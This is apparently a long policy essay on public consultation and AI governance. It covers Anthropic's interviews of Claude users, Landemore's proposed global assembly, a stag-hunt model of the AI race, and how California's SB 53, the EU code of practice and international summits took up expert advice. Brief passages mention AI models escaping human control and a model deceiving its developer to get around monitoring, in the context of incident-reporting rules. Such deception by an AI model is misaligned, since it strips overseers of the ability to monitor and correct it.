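In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked participants what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

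People raised existential risk in 6.7 percent of interviews, compared with 26.7 percent for unreliable answers and 22.3 percent for jobs and the economy. Bias (5 percent) and environmental harm (4 percent) came up less often. People named these concerns unprompted, and gave only 2.3 each on average. In the Swiss questionnaire, which mentioned the risk explicitly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Claude users may also worry less than people who avoid AI.

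At about the same time, Anthropic also commissioned a survey of the general public. Anthropic (2026) reports that only 15 percent of 51,993 Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Forty-seven percent chose legal liability for AI companies as one of the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety.

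Some of the other 73 percent may also have supported a slowdown, since people can support a measure without ranking it in their top three. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Anthropic's fieldwork ended in December 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

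The company responded to the interviews mainly with plans for more research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing. It did not promise to change the pace of development. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he gave other reasons.

In July 2026, Anthropic also asked the public for its hardest questions about AI. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) gives "Does AI make the world a more dangerous place?" as an example. In it, the company promises to report what it does about the questions and where it falls short. Canada's government did not report on its own consultation in such detail. But Anthropic's project is also an advertising campaign, and Creative Salon lists Claude as the brand and names the advertising agency. The sample question on the campaign page, Anthropic's *There’s hope in hard questions*, is about getting a medical diagnosis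 sooner. An advertisement can still collect honest questions, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic reports on them as promised.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, wants to use the companies' reach on a much larger scale. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already made the case for randomly chosen citizens. By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be time to start with a global assembly, so she proposed working up to one in three tiers:

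1. AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. The models would produce a draft within months, and could report the results for each region separately.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the text.

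If advanced AI arrived sooner than expected, the world would at least have the draft. The questions are also broader than those in most company consultations. For example, if people are asked what AI should never be allowed to do, they can answer that nobody should build superintelligence.

Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, and asking more of them would not solve this. Suppose 30 percent of adults use chatbots, and 20 percent of users and 50 percent of everyone else support a ban on superintelligence. Overall support is 41 percent (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50), but a consultation of every user would find only 20 percent support. Users do seem less worried about AI than non-users. In Anthropic's American survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use AI at all.

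She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this instead of discarding the constitutions. But those corrections often took generations, and she designed the first tier for a world that may have only a few years.

She also worries about the models that would write the draft. *The Economist* compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person and tended to flatten moral differences. Landemore suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements. This could expose a fault in one model but would be less effective at exposing a fault they share.

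It would also be hard to tell how the models turned millions of answers into a draft. A model can write a convincing justification for a summary that leaves out what many people said. Outside researchers could check the draft by sorting a random sample of the answers themselves and asking participants whether it represented them. Landemore mostly relies on the human discussions in the second and third tiers to catch such mistakes.

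In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise projects that replace citizens with AI simulations. Landemore's plan would consult real people, but a model that expanded a person's one-line answer into a detailed position would be doing something similar.

A smaller plan avoids some of these problems. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a nationally representative council of 100 people who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions for AI systems. They would know much more than the average chatbot user, but they could only choose from existing drafts, including some by frontier AI companies. Experts from government and industry would also prepare their training materials.

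### The race as a stag hunt

Even if the whole world approved a text, it would still have to change what companies and governments do. Landemore and Tang think it could because they see the AI race as a stag hunt. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's original story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The hunters all prefer the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

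The following table shows invented payoffs for two rivals, A and B. Each can race or "pace" (develop AI slowly enough to make it safe). Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by pacing if B paces (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). Both outcomes are therefore stable, and A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to pace. If p is the probability that B will pace, A can expect 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Pacing is better when p is greater than two-thirds.

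Trust is harder to maintain among several companies. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 90 percent chance of pacing, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is too low.

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better by racing whatever B did, so trusting B would not change A's choice. This would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang argue that the AI race is not one, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, and is therefore worth less than a shared slowdown.

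Whether they are right depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to a leader if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, while a shared slowdown is worth 4. The leader would prefer the slowdown only if the chance of catastrophe were above 20 percent. If the leader valued a catastrophe at −100, a chance of just under 1 percent would be enough. Rivals who disagree only about the risk may therefore rank racing and slowing down differently.

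The American government has acted as if the lead were worth more. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law: "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." In September 2026, Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow down. In the table, a penalty of 2 for pacing would reduce the payoff from a shared slowdown from 4 to 2, making racing the better choice even for a company that trusted its rivals completely.

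The government's position softened slightly at the end of that month. Company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that lets them meet regularly to set safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like informal permission to cooperate despite competition law, which the administration could withdraw if the companies used it to slow down. The next morning, the FTC revealed that it was investigating several of the signatories.

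### Could an assembly supply the trust?

Landemore and Tang think rivals need verification and a witness that all sides find credible before they will trust one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, which could help with verification. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But Austin points out that a government agency oversees that organisation, and nobody has that role for the AI companies' body.

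A global citizens' assembly would be the witness. The best argument for it is its independence, because neither the US nor the Chinese government could easily fill an assembly chosen by lottery with its own supporters. Both could still pressure members who live under their rule, and each would have to accept a lottery held in the other's territory.

Some scholars doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research, including Landemore's, that concentrates on lotteries and deliberation, and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how a democracy behaves. An assembly that meets for a few weekends and disbands has no voters behind it to punish a government that ignores its report.

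Without technical expertise, the members would also have to rely on inspectors to find out whether a company had secretly trained a larger model. But they could set limits in advance, as Xiyue recommends, for instance by deciding what counts as a breach of a pacing agreement and how soon inspectors must disclose one.

A company could break an agreement long before a new assembly had met, but a permanent assembly could respond sooner. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its first subject was climate change.

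Landemore accepts that no court could enforce the resulting text. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although many of its signatories violate it daily. She suggests that countries and companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. But the United States has considerable control over the supply of advanced chips and is also one of the countries the text would have to restrain. Enforcement matters less if the race is a stag hunt, since rivals who trust each other then have no reason to break away.

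An assembly seems better suited to showing that people in rival countries want a slowdown than to proving that a rival has slowed down. Evidence of public support could still help a leader who wants to negotiate but fears looking weak at home.

### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring public deliberation into talks that governments already hold. It aims to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance", with formal channels that would carry their conclusions to the United Nations. The organisation Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly, Ugandan Women in AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation.

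The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and, at the end of that month, published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for governments and others to discuss AI. In September, it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies.

This approach would be slower than asking hundreds of millions of chatbot users, but no AI company would have to collect or summarise the answers. A formal entry point would also give each assembly a known recipient for its advice, which most company consultations lack. Governments would not have to follow that advice, so the campaign would also need them to promise a public reply.

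Communities would probably start with what they have experienced, such as changes at work or a data centre nearby. Few would have direct experience of frontier AI systems escaping human control, so that risk may reach the UN by this route only if the people who write the toolkit include it.

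## How discussion reaches law and policy

A forum has uptake when its output has a traceable effect on a law, rule, budget or official document. An official can commission a report from experts, and a legislator can then use their answer in a bill. A drafting group can write a text for officials to adopt. Summits usually influence policy less directly. The host chooses an agenda, ministers agree on a statement, and companies sometimes make promises that a legislature later turns into legal duties.

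People can also bring their ideas into government by taking jobs there. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. This kind of influence leaves few written records, because officials don't need to cite arguments they already believe.

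### How to tell whether a forum made a difference

Matching text is the easiest evidence of a report's influence to check. If an unusual phrase from a report appears in a statute, somebody probably copied it, although legislators can copy a report's principles into a preamble and ignore its advice. An official citation shows that the drafters knew of a report, or at least wanted to appear to have read it. Timing is more useful for ruling out influence, since a report cannot have caused a clause that was in the bill a year earlier. The people involved may know why a decision was made, but they often have an interest in how others see it.

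Even all four together do not show whether the law would have been the same without the forum. It helps to look at a similar government that never convened one, and at advice the legislature received but rejected.

### California's working group

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from large AI models. He then asked three people to study how the state should approach the subject: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In a December 2024 update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a round of comments and a final report for the governor and legislature.

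Newsom had asked about generative AI in general, but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) understood the request to be about frontier models and concentrated on those in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They left out AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centres, and wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill.

The Joint California Policy Working Group released its draft report on frontier AI models on 18 March 2025, after about two dozen experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, had reviewed it. Anyone else had until 8 April to comment, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* (2025). The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* describes a form with five questions that commenters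 had to answer. The group received just over 60 submissions. Universities, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming anybody, so outsiders cannot match most of them to changes in the text. They do list the changes, and three of these can be followed into the law:

- They strengthened their criticism of rules that rely only on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The law still defines a frontier model by training compute alone.
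- They put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of the incidents companies must report. The law has a very narrow one.
- They added a discussion of protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. The bill covered contractors for a time, but legislators removed them before it passed.

Some comments had little chance of being adopted. Several people asked the group to consider jobs, worker training or particular uses of AI, and Bommasani and colleagues listed these as directions for further inquiry. Others addressed frontier models but proposed different policy tools. For example, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) discusses liability and insurance. The final report briefly mentions insurance as a way to change companies' incentives, but the law does not require insurance.

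### The report and the law side by side

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in early 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill, with no reporting or auditing requirements. Wiener said at the time that he was "closely monitoring" the working group, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The group published its final report on 17 June. On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments requiring companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

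| What Bommasani and colleagues advised | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and risk assessments | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Have independent third parties evaluate models, and protect the evaluators legally | Large developers describe how they use third parties, but need not use any |
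| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protection for employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may also report |
| Avoid using training compute alone, or the size of the developer, to decide who is covered | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
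| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the model | No such duty |

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that credit the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues name "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments for increasing transparency, but the legislature's version of the sentence leaves out third-party evaluations.

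A match in a provision that tells officials what to do is better evidence of influence. For any threshold, Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to consider all three when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. It is unlikely, though possible, that legislators arrived at the same set independently.

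Wiener told a committee that he had put parts of the report into the bill, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. The three leaders of the working group said the law moved California towards their principle of "trust but verify", in a statement printed in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). They and Newsom all had reasons to stress the connection between the report and the law. Newsom could present his veto of Wiener's previous bill as the start of something better. Wiener needed Newsom to sign the new one, and it would have been awkward for Newsom to veto a bill that drew on the advice of his own experts.

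Some of the law's provisions are older than the working group. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, so the report cannot have been their original source. The report may have made reviving some of them politically possible.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025 without a governor's working group, which allows a rough comparison. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, that both bills require safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California's bill also requires a transparency report for each released model and a way for employees to raise concerns inside the company, and the committee traces both requirements to the working group. The group's report is therefore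 more likely to have influenced those two provisions than the ones the bills share.

### What legislators removed

Companies and trade associations also influenced the bill, and the last amendments, in early September, mostly favored them. According to the committee, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum penalty for a single violation is now less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to those duties.

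Both sides used the report. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill followed the working group's principle of "trust but verify". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report's warning about thresholds based on a developer's size, and argued that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies. They represented what Bommasani and colleagues had written accurately. An official citation is weak evidence of influence if people can find support for opposite amendments in the same document.

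Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but he signed its successor, which has the same limit, so that criticism does not explain why he treated the two bills differently. They differ much more in what they require. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo audits and to be able to shut their models down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties for a first offence could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or roughly $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

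KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* presents SB 53 as shaped to suit the industry. It recalls that SB 1047 had been the main target of Silicon Valley lobbyists. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing. The law probably reflects both influences, with the experts supplying a respectable case for transparency and the companies able to accept it because it required little change from them.

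What remains may be hard to enforce. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without stronger checks, the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions.

California's first AI safety law might not require a report on the kind of event that most frightened the industry, because its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody and did less damage than that, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke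 it.

### The European code of practice

Europe's AI Act set new duties for providers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and required those whose models posed "systemic risk" to assess and reduce it. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which experts wrote after the Act became law. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code or by other means.

The European Commission began drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, universities and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text, and everyone else commented on successive drafts. Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access.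 The Commission could reply that it needed to ask the providers whether the measures would work.

The list of risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI became shorter during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, named six: cyberattacks, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second draft, from that December, kept discrimination on the list. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider and no longer listed the automation of AI research separately.

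The final code, published on 10 July 2025, required every signatory with a model in the top category to assess four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide whether their model poses any.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected to the third draft because it let companies treat fundamental rights as optional. The drafters had a legal argument for this, since the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even much weaker models can discriminate. But weaker models can also help with fraud or simple cyberattacks, so the argument does not settle which risks to list. Companies had lobbied for a shorter list, and it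 is impossible to tell from the published drafts whether the legal argument or the lobbying mattered more.

Most leading companies signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four compulsory risks, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

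California and the EU ended up with similar lists of AI risks. Both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and neither makes every frontier developer assess discrimination. Some of the same experts advised both, so the similarity is weaker evidence that these are the right risks to list than if the two had worked independently. Bengio reviewed the California draft and chaired one of the EU's working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of another EU group.

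Other parts of the AI Act have moved more slowly. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). People who had worked for years to get laws against discrimination by such systems now have to wait longer for the rules to apply.

### From "safety" to "impact"

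Governments have removed the word "safety" from the titles of the summits that began at Bletchley Park and from the names of two of their institutes.

| Date | What changed | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the "AI Safety Summit" | Conservative government |
| May 2024 | The "AI Seoul Summit" adds innovation and inclusivity to safety | South Korea, with the same British government as co-host |
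| February 2025 | Paris hosts the "AI Action Summit" | France |
| February 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Labour government, elected in July 2024 |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Trump administration, in office since January 2025 |
| February 2026 | Delhi hosts the "AI Impact Summit" | India |

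Expert argument explains little of this. If scientific advice had determined the summits' titles, "safety" should have stayed. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out only weeks before the Paris summit and did not conclude that the risks were smaller than governments had feared at Bletchley.

The change of subject fits better with the argument of expert critics who had said that Bletchley neglected work, inequality and the environment. The Paris programme covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The Indian government organised the Delhi summit around people, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. The critics got a broader agenda, but it also suited hosts who wanted investment, and there is no good way to tell which reason mattered more.

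Changes of government can explain only some of the shifts in the summits' titles and agendas. The Seoul summit broadened the agenda before either Britain or the United States changed government, and France had chosen its summit's title before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. A change of host is a simpler explanation for the titles. France and India each had less reason than Britain to make danger the main subject. France hopes its AI company Mistral can compete with American companies, and India wants to use AI for development.

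A change of government is the obvious cause of the American renaming. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he said that others had used regulation "under the guise of national security". The cause of the British renaming is less obvious, because Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it was elected, and it renamed Britain's institute only after Trump took office. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris summit's declaration.

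The new names are a poor guide to which risks the institutes study. The British institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change removed the word "safety", but people who wanted governments to talk less about catastrophe and more about present harms got nearly the opposite. CAISI has also continued to test models. According to Tanner and colleagues, in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

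It is less clear how much influence those tests will have. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The access is voluntary, and the order does not mention testing directly. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency a consultative role.

Summits can still affect law after their titles have changed. At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Bommasani and colleagues cited those commitments. California's legislators wanted to make such frameworks compulsory, and wrote in SB 53 that they were already an industry best practice. The promise became a legal duty about 16 months after Seoul in California, where many of the companies are based.

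The work can also stop earlier, before it reaches the leaders' texts. Officials updated the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian in June. They did invite the heads of several AI companies to lunch and adopt a declaration on protecting children online.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance began as a recommendation in an expert report. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the Secretary-General set up an advisory body in October 2023. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, partly because 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI. Governments accepted both recommendations that month, and the General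 Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

This is one of the clearest cases of governments taking up AI policy proposals, since they adopted both within a year in recognisable form. Adopting them may have been easy because neither body can tell a government what to do.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. During six months of consultations beforehand, governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that individuals could attend the meeting only if they represented an organisation.

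The submissions showed that groups disagreed about the agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A ministry in a country with few data centres may reasonably worry more about being left out than about losing control of a model it could never afford to train. The organisers gave a theme each to AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries, safety, and human rights, which included every group's priority without ranking them.

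The American representative, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU representative warned against a race to the bottom. At a closed discussion in late July, several policy specialists were fairly positive about the meeting, though others found the debate abstract. More than one considered the meeting the first real chance for the governments of poorer countries to influence global AI policy.

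Nobody has yet traced any of the 1,500 submissions to a decision, which is unsurprising because the Dialogue exists to exchange views. It meets again in New York in May 2027, so campaigns such as the Citizens' Track are trying to get assemblies' conclusions onto its agenda. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, and anyone who sends a submission risks the forum ending before governments give it something to decide.

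### The Paris Call

In November 2026 the French government tried working with a smaller group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its title included the word "safety", unlike that of the summit Paris had hosted 21 months earlier.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

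Without a deadline, nobody can say when a signatory has broken its promise. A company that has arranged no outside testing by 2028 could say that testing has not yet been appropriate. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but the companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, so journalists and researchers could check in February 2025 who had done so. The Paris Call could still be useful if members begin to share incident reports. A government could also later make the Call's promises binding, as California did with the promise to publish frameworks.

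### When governments acted on advice

Governments acted on experts' work most readily when they already needed an answer. Newsom had vetoed one bill and promised to work on another approach, and the European Commission had a legal deadline to meet. Canada's consultation preceded a strategy, but the government had not committed to using any particular comment.

The timing also mattered, because SB 53 was already moving through the legislature when the final report came out. If Wiener had waited for the report before introducing a bill, he would have had only three months to get it passed in 2025. Experts who finish a good report in a year with no suitable bill may have to wait for one, and by then their evidence about frontier models may be out of date.

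Companies were more willing to accept advice that required little of them. Legislators removed the requirement for an independent audit, which would have given an outsider the power to embarrass companies. They also removed provisions covering contractors, who often know from testing models about faults a company would rather keep private. Companies do not get everything they want, however. Meta and xAI could not prevent a European code they disliked, and California's trade associations failed to remove the revenue threshold they had criticised.

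A forum's scope also matters. California's group left work and the environment out of its report, and SB 53 places no duties on AI developers in either area. The report's scope cannot be the whole reason, because legislators can pass separate bills on subjects it omits. But a union that wanted rules on automation had no chapter to quote in the debate on SB 53, whereas Anthropic and the Chamber of Commerce could both quote the report.

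These conditions come from a few well-documented cases, several involving the same experts, so they are only a rough guide. California will soon provide another case. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, after consulting academics, companies and others. If the department repeats the working group's advice against relying on training compute alone, legislators will have to decide whether to follow it or reject it a second time.
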